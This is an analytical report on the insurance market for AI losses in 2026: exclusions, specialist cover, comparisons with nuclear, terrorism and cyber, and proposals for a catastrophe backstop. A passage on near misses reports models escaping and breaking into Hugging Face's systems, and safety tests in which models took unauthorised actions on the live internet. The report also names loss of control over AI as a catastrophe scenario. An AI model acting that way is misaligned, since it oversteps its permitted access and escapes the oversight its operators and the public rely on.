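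London underwriters have studied AI losses but have not agreed to exclude them. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) asked its members which AI losses worried them, because it had no market data on underwriting or claims. It received views from 144 people. The LMA's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* says the findings do not relate to specific wordings or exclusions. A panel of casualty reinsurers heard a report on the same scenarios that November, according to the LMA's *International Casualty Reinsurance Committee*. In April 2026 Hopkins, a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, showed the LMA's wordings forum the absolute exclusion, which was not an LMA model clause, as an example of what the market was doing.

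Howden Re finds London still open to insuring AI, partly because many claims resemble conventional negligence, although CSIS reports that the boards of the firms that run Lloyd's syndicates rank AI second only to geopolitical risk. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding express AI cover to their main commercial policies while American ones concentrate on exclusions. Lloyd's ordered its syndicates to deal with silent cyber in 2019, and Insurance Insider credits that order with pushing the change through several classes of insurance, but there is no obvious equivalent for AI.

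American supervisors have concentrated on how insurers use AI in their own operations. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on this in December 2023, but it does not affect what insurers' policies cover. CSIS wants the NAIC to convene a working group on AI exclusions before the current wording becomes entrenched. China's government has encouraged insurers to cover AI. In March 2026 four of its agencies issued guidelines that made AI a priority for specialised insurance, and the state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted cover for claims that AI-generated content infringes someone's rights.

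### Why insurers hold back

The largest brokers dislike broad exclusions. On a call with investors in October 2026, John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty". He also described claims so far as very limited (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh's opposition is unsurprising because it wants to offer its customers broad cover, but it can also move those customers to rivals of the insurers that add exclusions.

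Doyle's colleague Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argued more persuasively that where AI is an evolution of an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle" from the causes of a loss. Suppose an engineer designs a balcony, has an AI system check the calculations, and then rechecks them by hand. If the balcony collapses, the engineer's client has an ordinary negligence claim in which AI played some part. A professional liability policy that excludes every such claim may soon leave most of an engineer's work uninsured.

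Nuclear accidents were much easier to separate from ordinary business than AI is, because most companies had no reactor and never expected to need one. Big “I” cites a finding by the consultancy Bain that 95 percent of US companies use generative AI. Such wide use makes c, the profit lost to rivals in the earlier model, very large, and c grows as customers use AI for more of their work. Expected claims probably grow too, but an insurer notices a lost customer immediately.

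Insurers seem to recognise this. Chubb is among the companies that filed for AI exclusions, yet its *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* advises buyers to treat AI as "a multiplier of existing insured perils". Chubb expects many AI incidents to look like familiar claims for fraud, negligent advice or injury. The two positions are compatible if Chubb wants the exclusion for a few unusual customers and intends to keep insuring the rest.

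The soft market adds to the pressure, though it is uneven. In its outlook for 2027, the broker WTW expects prices for large property programmes to fall by as much as 25 percent, while the more troubled umbrella classes still face double-digit increases (Recamara, 2026, *Excess casualty rates may be peaking as property keeps falling, WTW says*). This may help explain why so many AI exclusions are for umbrella and excess policies. Where cover is scarce, a customer is less likely to find a rival insurer that leaves the exclusion out. Insurers also have more to fear from these policies because they pay the largest claims.

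Insurers that want to exclude AI point to the rise in litigation. According to figures compiled by Testudo and published by Gallagher, American lawsuits involving generative AI increased by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, and by 137 percent in 2025 alone. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting number of cases. Patent infringement made up about 12 percent of the lawsuits, copyright 11 percent, and privacy and similar claims 10 percent. Patent claims normally need a specialist policy, so lawsuits can increase without producing many claims on general liability insurance. That would make the figures consistent with Doyle's remark.

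### What businesses can buy instead

A small market in affirmative AI cover has formed. The oldest product is Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018. The insurer and customer agree on a performance target for an AI system, and the policy pays if the system misses it. If the target error rate is 2 percent and the actual rate is 5 percent, the customer can claim without proving that anyone was negligent. Munich Re has evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insured it this way.

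Armilla, backed by the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital, covers underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added express AI cover to seven of its existing products, so its customers did not need a separate policy.

Testudo's product, launched in January 2026, comes closest to replacing what CG 40 47 removes. It covers injury and property damage caused by reliance on AI outputs, as well as financial loss, defamation, copyright infringement and leaked data. The product is for companies that use AI systems bought from others. According to Big “I”, Testudo would not initially insure the developers of those systems, or firms that customise a general model to build their own product.

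AXA XL's generative AI endorsement to its cyber policy has the opposite restriction, covering companies that develop or deploy their own models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Most businesses use a supplier's model, which an insurer can inspect much less easily than one its customer controls.

Testudo asks customers few questions. Lewin-Smith told S&P Global Market Intelligence that the company could quote a price within an hour, based on the customer's model provider, its use of the model and general facts about the business. This makes the cover convenient to sell, but the insurer learns little about whether anyone checks the model's answers, which leaves it open to adverse selection.

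Small businesses still have little replacement cover available to them. Trades Coverage found no separate AI policy for contractors from admitted (state-licensed) insurers. By contrast, customers could already buy a cyber policy when insurers excluded cyber losses from other policies. Fenwick describes policies that explicitly cover AI as early-stage and not yet widely adopted. It suggests that companies consider a captive, a subsidiary set up to insure its parent business, but few small contractors could afford one.

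Many businesses may not buy AI cover even if it becomes easier to find. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies, more than 90 percent said they needed it, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. But people often say they want insurance and then don't buy it. Many businesses turned down terrorism cover when insurers had to offer it in 2002, and almost nobody bought Marsh's pandemic policy before COVID-19. Customers whose existing policies still don't mention AI have even less reason to pay extra.

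### One model failure at many firms

Suppose thousands of factories use the same generative AI model to choose settings for industrial dryers. After an update, the model recommends temperatures that are too high, and dryers catch fire at 400 factories. The fires injure visitors and employees, destroy parts of the factories and spread to neighbouring buildings. At many other factories, safety switches stop the dryers in time, and the only loss is a week's production.

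For a typical American factory, the policies would probably respond as follows:

| Loss | Policy most likely to pay | What could prevent payment |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor's injury | General liability | CG 40 47 |
| Damage to a neighbour's building | General liability | CG 40 47 |
| Employee's injury | Workers' compensation | Very little, since nearly every state forbids exclusions by cause |
| Fire damage to the factory | Property | A strict cyber clause, such as LMA5401 |
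| Income lost because of the fire | Property, if it includes business interruption | Either of the London cyber clauses, LMA5400 or LMA5401 |
| Income lost where nothing burned | Cyber, if it covers failures of a supplier's system | No cyber policy, or a narrow definition of failure |
| Shareholders' claims against directors | Directors' and officers' | An absolute AI exclusion |

Most of the injuries and fire damage would therefore still be covered if the limits were high enough. Cover is weakest for income lost where nothing burned. A property policy normally covers lost income only if there is physical damage, and most small firms have no cyber policy. If a firm does have one, its insurer may argue that the model never stopped working and only gave bad answers. If a factory's fire damage were excluded, it would probably be by a cyber clause, since the ISO AI forms do not apply to property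 insurance.

The exclusions make more difference to the insurer across all its policies. Suppose each of the 400 fires leads to $2 million of claims from visitors and neighbours, and one insurer covers 40 of the factories. It would pay $80 million without AI exclusions, or $60 million if it had attached CG 40 47 to ten of the 40 policies. An insurer that attaches the exclusion only to the policies of a few high-risk customers gets little protection from a failure of this kind, because its ordinary customers all use the same model.

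An engineering consultant that set up the model for several factories could also face claims that fall under its professional liability policy. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, say an insurer may agree to cover a person's failure to notice an AI error but not a fault in the customer's own systems. They add that repeated errors by one tool might count as a single claim or as many. For example, 40 clients might each lose $500,000 when the consultant's policy has a $5 million limit and a $100,000 deductible for each claim. The insurer would pay $5 million if the losses counted as one claim, or $16 million if they counted as 40 and the policy had no yearly cap.

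The factories could try to recover their uninsured losses from the model's developer. But developers' standard contracts typically limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous twelve months. A factory that paid $60,000 in that time would recover at most $60,000, however much income it had lost. A property insurer that paid for the fire and then pursued the developer would generally face the same limit. The developer's own insurance would help little, because the largest AI companies have far less cover than the lawsuits against them could cost.

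A factory with a specialist AI policy would be better off, since the policy's $25 million limit is far more than the $2 million the factory owes its visitors and neighbours. But if the specialist insured 100 of the 400 factories, it would owe $200 million after one faulty update. The limit for each customer would not reduce that total, because each claim would be far below it.

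## Which pattern catastrophic AI risk is following

The dryer fires would be expensive, but insurers as a group could pay for them. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes losses so large, or so closely linked, that insurers as a group could not pay for them. This differs from the claims for defamation, copyright infringement and faulty advice that businesses already face, and insurers may act early on one problem and late on the other.

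Almost everything insurers have done about AI so far concerns everyday claims. ISO's forms change only liability policies, and one removes only cover for defamation and similar claims. Insurers changed property policies too when they excluded nuclear accidents and terrorism, because a disaster does much of its damage to buildings and to the income of the businesses inside them.

An exclusion aimed at catastrophe would be narrower than CG 40 47, which removes cover both for one wrong answer about nuts and for a fault that injures people at 400 factories. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the insurance firm AIUC, advises insurers to cover AI agents expressly but exclude losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the model. CG 40 47 would also protect an insurer in a catastrophe, but the insurer may have attached it only out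 of worry about lawsuits, so its use doesn't show that the insurer expected a catastrophe.

Insurers have also excluded part of the catastrophic risk from AI through clauses that don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues worry most about dangers that include biological attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over advanced AI. If attackers used a model to design a virus, most American business interruption cover would not pay for the lost income, because it excludes losses caused by viruses. If an AI agent shut down a power grid, the London cyber clauses would probably exclude most of a factory's losses. Workers' compensation would still pay for injuries at work, and liability policies without an AI clause might pay for injuries to the public. Silent cover for an AI catastrophe is therefore patchier than silent cover for terrorism was in 2001.

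### What insurers could pay

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. It warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, has the capacity to cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers might also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes (2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Anthropic also warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

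Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they have good reason to include remote ones. Anthropic evidently thought the gap worth disclosing, but the warning is not an estimate of its size.

Trout and colleagues roughly estimate that a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but stay within their capacity, while far larger losses would exceed it. By their count, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one fault could affect thousands of policyholders.

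Developers' own cover is far smaller. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that the broker Aon had arranged up to $300 million of cover for OpenAI against emerging AI risks. Another person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the true figure was much lower. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said that the industry did not yet have enough capacity for the companies that build the leading models. He said insurers could not afford one provider's mistake turning into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

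Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives. CSIS objects that captives do nothing to deepen the wider insurance market.

Victims of a catastrophe might recover more by pursuing the AI developer than its insurer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion in hand, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. But he also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and money needed for those purchases is not reserved for victims.

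The insurance industry's own assessment addresses a narrower question, whether generative AI is insurable. The Geneva Association (2025) rated it against nine criteria that Baruch Berliner proposed in 1982. Five are actuarial: whether losses occur at random, the largest possible loss, the average loss, how often losses occur, and how much more the customer knows than the insurer. The others concern premiums, coverage limits, public policy and the law. Only actuarial criteria received the worst ratings. A summary by the Geneva Association (2026) singles out the largest possible loss, the average loss and the customer's better information. In one passage, CSIS names loss frequency instead of average loss, but the Geneva Association (2025) expected claims to become frequent enough to meet that criterion in the medium term.

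The Geneva Association calls its ratings inherently subjective, and most of its examples are everyday risks, such as misinformation, copyright infringement and deepfake fraud. But it warns that losses from AI failures may exceed the capacity of traditional insurance markets. A peril that fails the test of maximum loss can still be partly insurable. Nuclear power fails that test by a wide margin, yet private insurers sell $500 million of liability cover for each American reactor site.

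### The perils compared

The Geneva Association, an industry body, made its warning about capacity public in October 2025, and underwriters could have acted on it. That is therefore the latest reasonable date to use in the comparison for a first credible warning about catastrophic AI losses.

| Peril | First credible warning | First major insured loss | First mover, and general exclusion | Replacement cover | Government backstop |
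|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents, US | 1955 or 1957 | None before the exclusion | Primary insurers, 1957–58 | Pools, formed in 1956 | Price-Anderson Act, 1957 |
| Terrorism, Britain | IRA attacks from the 1970s | Baltic Exchange bomb, 1992 | Reinsurers, 1992–93 | Pool Re, 1993 | Treasury guarantee, 1993 |
| Terrorism, US | New York bomb, 1993 | 11 September 2001 | Reinsurers, January 2002 | A small separate market | Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, November 2002 |
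| Disease, US | SARS, 2003 | COVID-19, 2020 | ISO, 2007 | Almost none | None |
| Disease, Britain | SARS, 2003 | COVID-19, 2020 | London underwriters and reinsurers, 2020–21 | Almost none | None |
| Cyber, London | Supervisor's letter, 2016 | NotPetya, 2017 | The supervisor, then Lloyd's, from 2020 | Separate cyber policies, already on sale | Only for cyberterrorism |
| Everyday AI losses | 2025 or earlier | None clear | ISO and primary insurers, not yet general | Specialist policies, mostly up to $50 million | None |
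| Catastrophic AI losses | October 2025 or earlier | None | Nobody yet | None | Proposals only |

For cyber, CSIS notes that Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018, and that the American terrorism programme can apply to a cyberattack if the Treasury certifies it.

### Is AI following nuclear power?

There is a good case that catastrophic AI risk is following the nuclear pattern. Insurers are writing exclusions before any major loss, and the warnings are public. AI developers are in much the same position as the first reactor companies, which wanted far more cover than insurers could offer. Because few companies build the most capable models, a law could make them liable for accidents, as nuclear law directs claims to the reactor's operator. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance on the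 nuclear model.

Nuclear insurers formed their pools before they excluded nuclear risk from ordinary liability policies, and the pools were the reason for the exclusion. For most suppliers, the exclusion removed cover only where a pool policy or a federal indemnity protected them instead.

AI has no equivalent. The specialist insurers sell $25 million to $50 million of cover per customer, and a captive insurer holds only one company's money. Trout and colleagues propose a mutual through which the leading developers would insure one another against catastrophe, modeled partly on the reactor owners' mutual. It would have to raise money from very few members, all in one line of business. The stock liability pool of 1959 had 141 members, whose income came mostly from fire, car and factory insurance, and a reactor accident would not have reduced that income. An AI catastrophe could damage every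 member of the developers' mutual at once, through regulation and lost customers, just when the mutual needed their money. Trout and colleagues expect an "AI Three Mile Island" to hurt all the developers.

Copying the nuclear clause without a pool behind it would leave less insurance money to pay claims. In the dryer example, 400 factories owe visitors and neighbours $2 million each, or $800 million in total. Suppose the developer has $300 million of insurance that also protects the factories, and the factories' own policies exclude any claim that the developer's policy covers. As in the nuclear clause, the exclusion still applies after the $300 million has run out. Insurance then pays less than 40% of what the factories owe, whereas ordinary policies might have paid all of it.

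### Is AI following cyber?

Many people in insurance think AI is following an earlier pattern. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, has said that the industry is using the "same playbook" of excluding the losses and then selling a new product.

CSIS, which quotes her, finds the same comparison across the industry. Some of the evidence supports it. CFC has added express AI cover to existing products, and specialists sell separate policies. In the Geneva Association's 2025 survey, customers most wanted AI cover inside their cyber policies, and more than 40 percent also saw a place for separate AI insurance. Everyday AI losses should also be insurable, as ransomware losses are, because they usually affect one company at a time and will leave a record of claims.

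In May 2026, insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued that fears about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They pointed out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to grow as one did for cyber.

For everyday losses they are probably right, though two things could slow the process. The first is that nobody has yet forced insurers to end silent AI cover, as the supervisor and then Lloyd's did with silent cyber cover in London. Trout and colleagues want the same two bodies to set a deadline for AI, and CSIS wants American insurers to declare, line by line, whether they cover it. The second is how fast AI is changing. CSIS says cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, while Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every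 four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, and last year's claims would be a poor guide to next year's.

The cyber pattern is much less reassuring about catastrophes. Separate cyber policies never offered as much cover as Merck had claimed under policies that didn't mention cyber attacks, and Lloyd's later excluded the worst state-backed attacks from these separate policies. If AI follows the same pattern, businesses will have decent cover for ordinary mistakes and very little for a disaster.

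Cyber insurers already faced the accumulation of losses across many companies from a single attack, as when NotPetya reached around 2,000 companies. CSIS therefore overstates the contrast when it argues that AI is harder to insure than cyber because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. A shared AI model may well make accumulation worse.

### Is AI following terrorism?

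For catastrophic losses, AI most closely resembles terrorism before 2001. American insurers had seen two costly bombings by then but still covered terrorism without charging for it. The AIUC report estimates that most of their exposure to AI agents today is also silent, meaning that their policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. In the earlier model, M is near zero because few insurers seem to hold capital against an AI catastrophe, and the soft market keeps c high. A disaster would change both M and c within weeks.

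The withdrawal might be faster than in 2001. ISO had to draft its terrorism exclusion after the attacks, and state regulators then had to review it. Regulators in nearly every state have already approved some insurers' AI exclusions for liability policies, so those insurers could add them at the next renewal. Reinsurers need no approval and could exclude AI from most treaties on the following 1 January.

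Trout and colleagues fear that this would multiply the damage. In their worst case, a disaster that does about $100 billion of direct damage costs the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, partly because insurers withdraw and companies stop using AI. They base the size of the loss on studies of cyber catastrophes, and the effect of the withdrawal on the aftermath of 11 September. The second comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the known harm from terrorism exclusions fell mainly on large buildings in big cities. But far more businesses use AI than owned such buildings, so a withdrawal of AI cover could affect more of them.

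The cause of an AI catastrophe may also be harder to identify than that of the 2001 attacks, which were recognized as terrorism within hours. Investigators might need months to establish what a model had done, and insurers might attribute the losses to something other than AI. For example, if criminals used AI to attack a cloud provider, underwriters could respond with stricter cyber exclusions and leave the AI wording unchanged.

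### Has a precursor already happened?

Several incidents in 2026 were near misses. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems but did not touch customer data. In August, Meta disclosed a similar escape, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. CSIS describes these cases and finds that none of the summer's escapes did substantial harm. Insurers gained information about what could go wrong without having to pay large claims.

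A large theft would be harder to classify. Suppose hackers hijack a company's own AI tool and use it to steal $1 billion. Insurers might owe little of that. According to CSIS, covering stolen financial assets requires a separate crime policy, which most companies don't have. Underwriters would also have to judge how much the tool contributed. If the hackers could have stolen the money without it, insurers would probably tighten their crime policies and leave their AI wording unchanged.

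Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is large enough to count as a major loss, but it was for a copyright claim, and insurers paid at most part of it. It belongs with the everyday losses, and underwriters can learn little from it about a catastrophe.

### A split between everyday and catastrophic losses

The evidence best supports the view that insurance for everyday AI losses is following the pattern of cyber, while insurance for catastrophic AI losses still resembles that for terrorism before 2001. Insurers have treated smaller and larger losses from the same peril differently before. ISO's terrorism clause kept cover for smaller attacks but not for most nuclear, chemical and biological ones, and Lloyd's lets syndicates insure a state-backed cyberattack on one company but not one that disables a country.

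It is difficult to draw a line between everyday and catastrophic AI losses. If a model's wrong answer costs one firm $50,000, that is an everyday claim, but the same loss at 100,000 firms totals $5 billion. Neither the firm nor its insurer can tell from one claim whether the loss is isolated or widespread, and CG 40 47 treats both alike. A threshold, such as the $25 million in the terrorism exclusion, would separate them, but the firm would not know whether it was covered until everyone else's losses were known.

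The comparison with cyber is more certain than the comparison with terrorism, because insurers are already selling AI policies and paying AI claims. The terrorism comparison is a forecast of how insurers would react to a disaster, and a pool or backstop set up beforehand could make it wrong.

### Proposals for a backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for catastrophic AI losses, much like the one in the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurance would pay first, up to roughly $500 million, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions and then the federal government. CSIS says the order matters more than the exact amounts. If the industry fund covered $20 billion, a $60 billion catastrophe would cost insurers $500 million, AI companies $20 billion and taxpayers $39.5 billion.

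The law would have to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. CSIS cites Merck's dispute with its insurers over NotPetya as a warning. They fought over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion in claims until January 2024, when they settled the day before a hearing in New Jersey's highest court.

CSIS itself identifies the main weakness in the nuclear comparison. About a hundred American reactors stand at known sites under one regulator, while businesses have built AI into millions of processes, and a single fault could cause losses in thousands of places. CSIS also wants an incident database first, so that Congress has loss data when it designs the scheme. But years of small incidents may reveal little about a catastrophe, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act with almost no accidents to learn from.

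CSIS replies to sceptics such as Abraham and Sharkey that a backstop nobody needs would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But an unused guarantee still has value to the companies that hold it, as with the Price-Anderson Act, and may make them less careful. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism programme has had this effect.

The alternative may be a free, unwritten government guarantee. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses "charity hazard", in which companies take less care, or buy less insurance, because they expect a rescue. For AI, this requires a disaster big enough to force an emergency response and an industry that the government thinks it cannot let fail. The precedents are mixed. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the companies relied on public emergency services and funds, but public help was otherwise quite limited. If a rescue is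 likely anyway, the government does better to charge for it beforehand and attach safety conditions.

Cristian Trout, the AIUC report's lead author, had proposed a way to do this two years earlier in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024). Developers of the most advanced models would be solely liable for catastrophic accidents and some near misses, without proof of fault but up to a cap, and would have to insure against that liability. Trout argues that insurance should be compulsory because the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger. He expects insurers to pool their capacity, which would also remove the competition that discourages them from demanding safety measures. He doubts that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful. Private insurers could not sell anything close to $200 billion of cover,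 so a cap near that level would need another source of money.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government indemnity for losses that insurers can't cover. Developers would pay a risk-based fee for each training run above a set amount of computing power. To estimate the risk, the government would regularly survey independent experts and the developers, and pay them by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expect 20 percent to call a disaster likely and 30 percent do, those 30 percent earn a bonus. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly when most others are honest.

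The fees would help fund safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. To find a project's total funding, the government adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. A project with a single $4 million contribution gets no match.

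Developers would have a motive to understate the risk. Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when setting its fee, filling most of the panel with independent experts and fining collusion. He admits that both mechanisms need more testing. Honest experts can also be badly wrong, which is a deeper problem. If fees had been based on the Brookhaven report's estimates of the probability of a reactor accident, the highest would have been 10,000 times the lowest.

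Trout also proposes that the scheme expire, or shift more of the risk to developers, as they become able to bear it. He concedes that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. The fee could only help prevent such a loss, by making dangerous training runs more expensive.

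## Market signals that would show a turning point

If cover for an AI catastrophe is now in the same position as terrorism cover before 2001, it could disappear quickly. Most customers would find out only when their policies came up for renewal, but the change would appear sooner in reinsurance treaties, supervisors' orders and new clauses.

The first turning point, "general exclusion", comes when insurers attach an AI exclusion to most of the policies they renew in a class, such as general liability. The second, "priced return", comes when a customer who has lost that cover can buy it back for a stated premium, with a limit close to what the old policy would have paid. Counting renewals is better than counting all policies in force, because a new clause reaches existing policies only as they renew.

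Insurers can start selling separately priced cover for a risk before they widely exclude it. The nuclear pools sold cover a year before insurers excluded nuclear accidents from liability policies. American terrorism cover, by contrast, came back almost eleven months after most reinsurers withdrew, and pandemic cover has hardly come back. By December 2026, insurers had not widely excluded AI. They had begun selling priced cover for everyday AI losses, but not for catastrophic ones.

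### How much each signal is worth

A signal is good evidence if it is much more likely when a turning point is coming than when it isn't. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that you see a 20 percent chance of AI exclusions becoming general within eighteen months. Brokers then report AI exclusions in most reinsurance treaties. If such reports had a 60 percent chance of appearing before general exclusion and a 3 percent chance otherwise, your estimate should rise to about 83 percent. If insurers instead file twice as many AI forms as the year before, and that had a 90 percent chance of happening before general exclusion and a 70 percent chance otherwise, your estimate should rise only to about 24 percent. Differences like this explain most of the ranking below.

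| Rank | Signal | Points to | Timing in earlier cases | False alarm if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exclusions in reinsurance treaties | General exclusion | Led for terrorism; lagged for nuclear accidents and cyber | Reinsurers drop the demand before signing, or another clause restores most of the cover |
| 2 | A supervisor's order to state cover | Either | Led for cyber | It only asks for information, or covers only insurers' own use of AI |
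| 3 | Formation of a pool | Priced return | Led for nuclear accidents; roughly coincided with withdrawal for British terrorism | Members pledge too little to cover a large loss |
| 4 | Optional clauses becoming standard | General exclusion | Roughly coincided with it | Insurers file the clause but attach it to few policies |
| 5 | Clauses triggered by the size of an event | General exclusion of catastrophic losses | Just before it for American terrorism | Few insurers adopt the clause |
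| 6 | A backstop bill with government support | Priced return | Led for nuclear accidents; lagged for American terrorism | Only one chamber passes it, as in 2001 |
| 7 | Price and limits of stand-alone cover | Priced return | Cyber prices jumped in 2020–21 without a withdrawal | Prices are moving across the whole market |

Treaty exclusions rank first among these signals because one reinsurer's decision affects a whole class of policies at every insurer it reinsures, and because the reinsurer may lose business by insisting on the exclusion. A supervisor's order binds even more insurers, but it requires them only to state whether they cover a risk and leaves the choice to them. The London cyber order led to both exclusions and affirmative cover.

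The formation of an insurance pool ranks high as a signal because members must pledge capital, though the evidence for this comes from only two perils. A clause that had become standard would be almost conclusive, but by then the change would already have happened. Outsiders usually see a filing instead, which may only give the insurer the option of using the clause. Bills and price changes are weaker signals, because legislators can easily introduce a bill and prices move for many reasons unrelated to AI.

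### Treaties and supervisors in December 2026

Reinsurance treaties are private, so the best public evidence is the reports brokers publish in the days after each renewal date. About half of the world's reinsurance renews on 1 January, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, but those renewals are weighted towards European business. Asia-Pacific renewals are concentrated on 1 April, and American ones on 1 June and 1 July. So even if terms change little in January, reinsurers of American liability policies might still change theirs six months later.

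No general exclusion for AI in reinsurance treaties was visible by December 2026. The only sign of one was DAC Beachcroft's forecast in Reinsurance News that reinsurers might ask for exclusions. The *2027 Renewal Outlook* (2026) from Marsh Re, the reinsurance broker called Guy Carpenter until September, warns of gaps in wording on AI but does not report that reinsurers are excluding it.

Reinsurers sound undecided about AI. Munich Re's *Risks are becoming more global and more volatile* (2026) says that standards for covering cyber risk now exist but those for AI are "yet to come". Thierry Léger, who runs the reinsurer SCOR, said that AI lawsuits already numbered in the hundreds and were "just the beginning" (Mixides, *SCOR leans into AI as reinsurer warns of governance and liability challenges*, 2026). He added that it was too early to know which kinds of policy would pay. Both companies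 also described AI as a business opportunity, and a reinsurer that hopes to sell AI cover has a reason not to sound alarmed.

A treaty can also exclude AI losses without naming AI. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Potential for AI (cyber) exposure in LMA model cyber clauses* (2026) includes clauses for liability treaties in its review. Searching treaties only for "artificial intelligence" will miss such exclusions.

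Supervisors' orders are public, and there was none for AI. In May 2026 Rachel Turk, who oversees market performance at Lloyd's, complained that it was not always clear whether underwriters meant cyber policies to cover liability. But she urged the market to regulate itself, according to Wells's *Lloyd’s warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* (2026), and told Insurance Times that Lloyd's was "not seeking to become prescriptive". The Bank of England's insurance supervisor, the PRA, treats AI mainly as a matter of insurers' financial soundness and operational resilience, according to Debevoise's *The PRA’s Insurance Supervision Priorities for 2026* (2026). That could lead to questions about silent AI cover, as it did for cyber, but the PRA's first cyber survey came more than four years before Lloyd's cyber order took effect.

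### Clauses, prices and public money

The trade press gives conflicting impressions of how far AI exclusions have spread. In September, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described most insurers as silent on AI. Eight weeks later, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Both can be true if exclusions are spreading from a low base. In December, Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, still described the ISO forms as optional.

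Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), thinks insurers will probably use the exclusions they have filed, but says nobody will know how widely until policies renew. The most useful signal would be a large broker's count, by class, of renewed policies with and without an AI exclusion. If ISO moved its exclusion from an optional endorsement into the basic liability form, that would be nearly as useful, because policies would then exclude AI unless insurers acted to restore cover.

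Clauses triggered by the size of an event are easy to recognise because they state a threshold, which might be a sum of money, as in the terrorism exclusion, or the number of businesses affected by one model failure. Neither ISO's AI forms nor the absolute exclusion that Hopkins showed London underwriters includes a threshold. If ISO's planned exclusions for AI agents included one, that would be the clearest sign that insurers had begun to treat catastrophic losses separately.

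Stand-alone cover is harder to track because insurers quote prices privately. Readers can ask brokers for the premium per $1 million of cover for similar customers, and for the most the insurer would pay all its customers after one failure. Published limits show only the most it would pay one customer. Agent Insured, an anonymous website and so a weak source, puts Testudo's limit at $9.25 million. It also reports that two insurers, Beazley and QBE, cap AI payouts in their cyber policies at about 10 percent of the policy limit, so a $10 million policy would pay at most about $1 million for an AI loss.

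More insurers are entering the market. Howden Re reports that Apollo's Syndicate 1971 at Lloyd's has begun to sell liability cover to AI developers and has a separate product for businesses that use AI. This is some evidence that insurers are again covering everyday losses for a premium. Catastrophic losses still have neither a pool nor a backstop bill with government support, only the proposals from CSIS and from Trout and his colleagues.

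Not every insurer wants AI to become a separate class of insurance. The head of the cyber practice at the insurer HSB argued in October for keeping AI-powered attacks within cyber insurance (Snape, 2026, *You can't really separate them*). If that view prevails, part of the AI risk would stay covered without a period of general exclusion.

### The January 2027 renewals

Reinsurers are approaching the 1 January 2027 renewals with more capital than ever. Marsh Re projects that dedicated reinsurance capital will reach $705 billion in 2026, up 6 percent in a year, while reinsurance premiums fell 7 percent in the first half. Insurance Business' *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026) forecasts one of the strongest buyer's markets in a decade. Low catastrophe losses have helped, and led Munich Re to raise its profit forecast for the year to €6.6 billion (Rosanes, *Low catastrophe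 losses drive Munich Re guidance raise ahead of soft renewal*, 2026).

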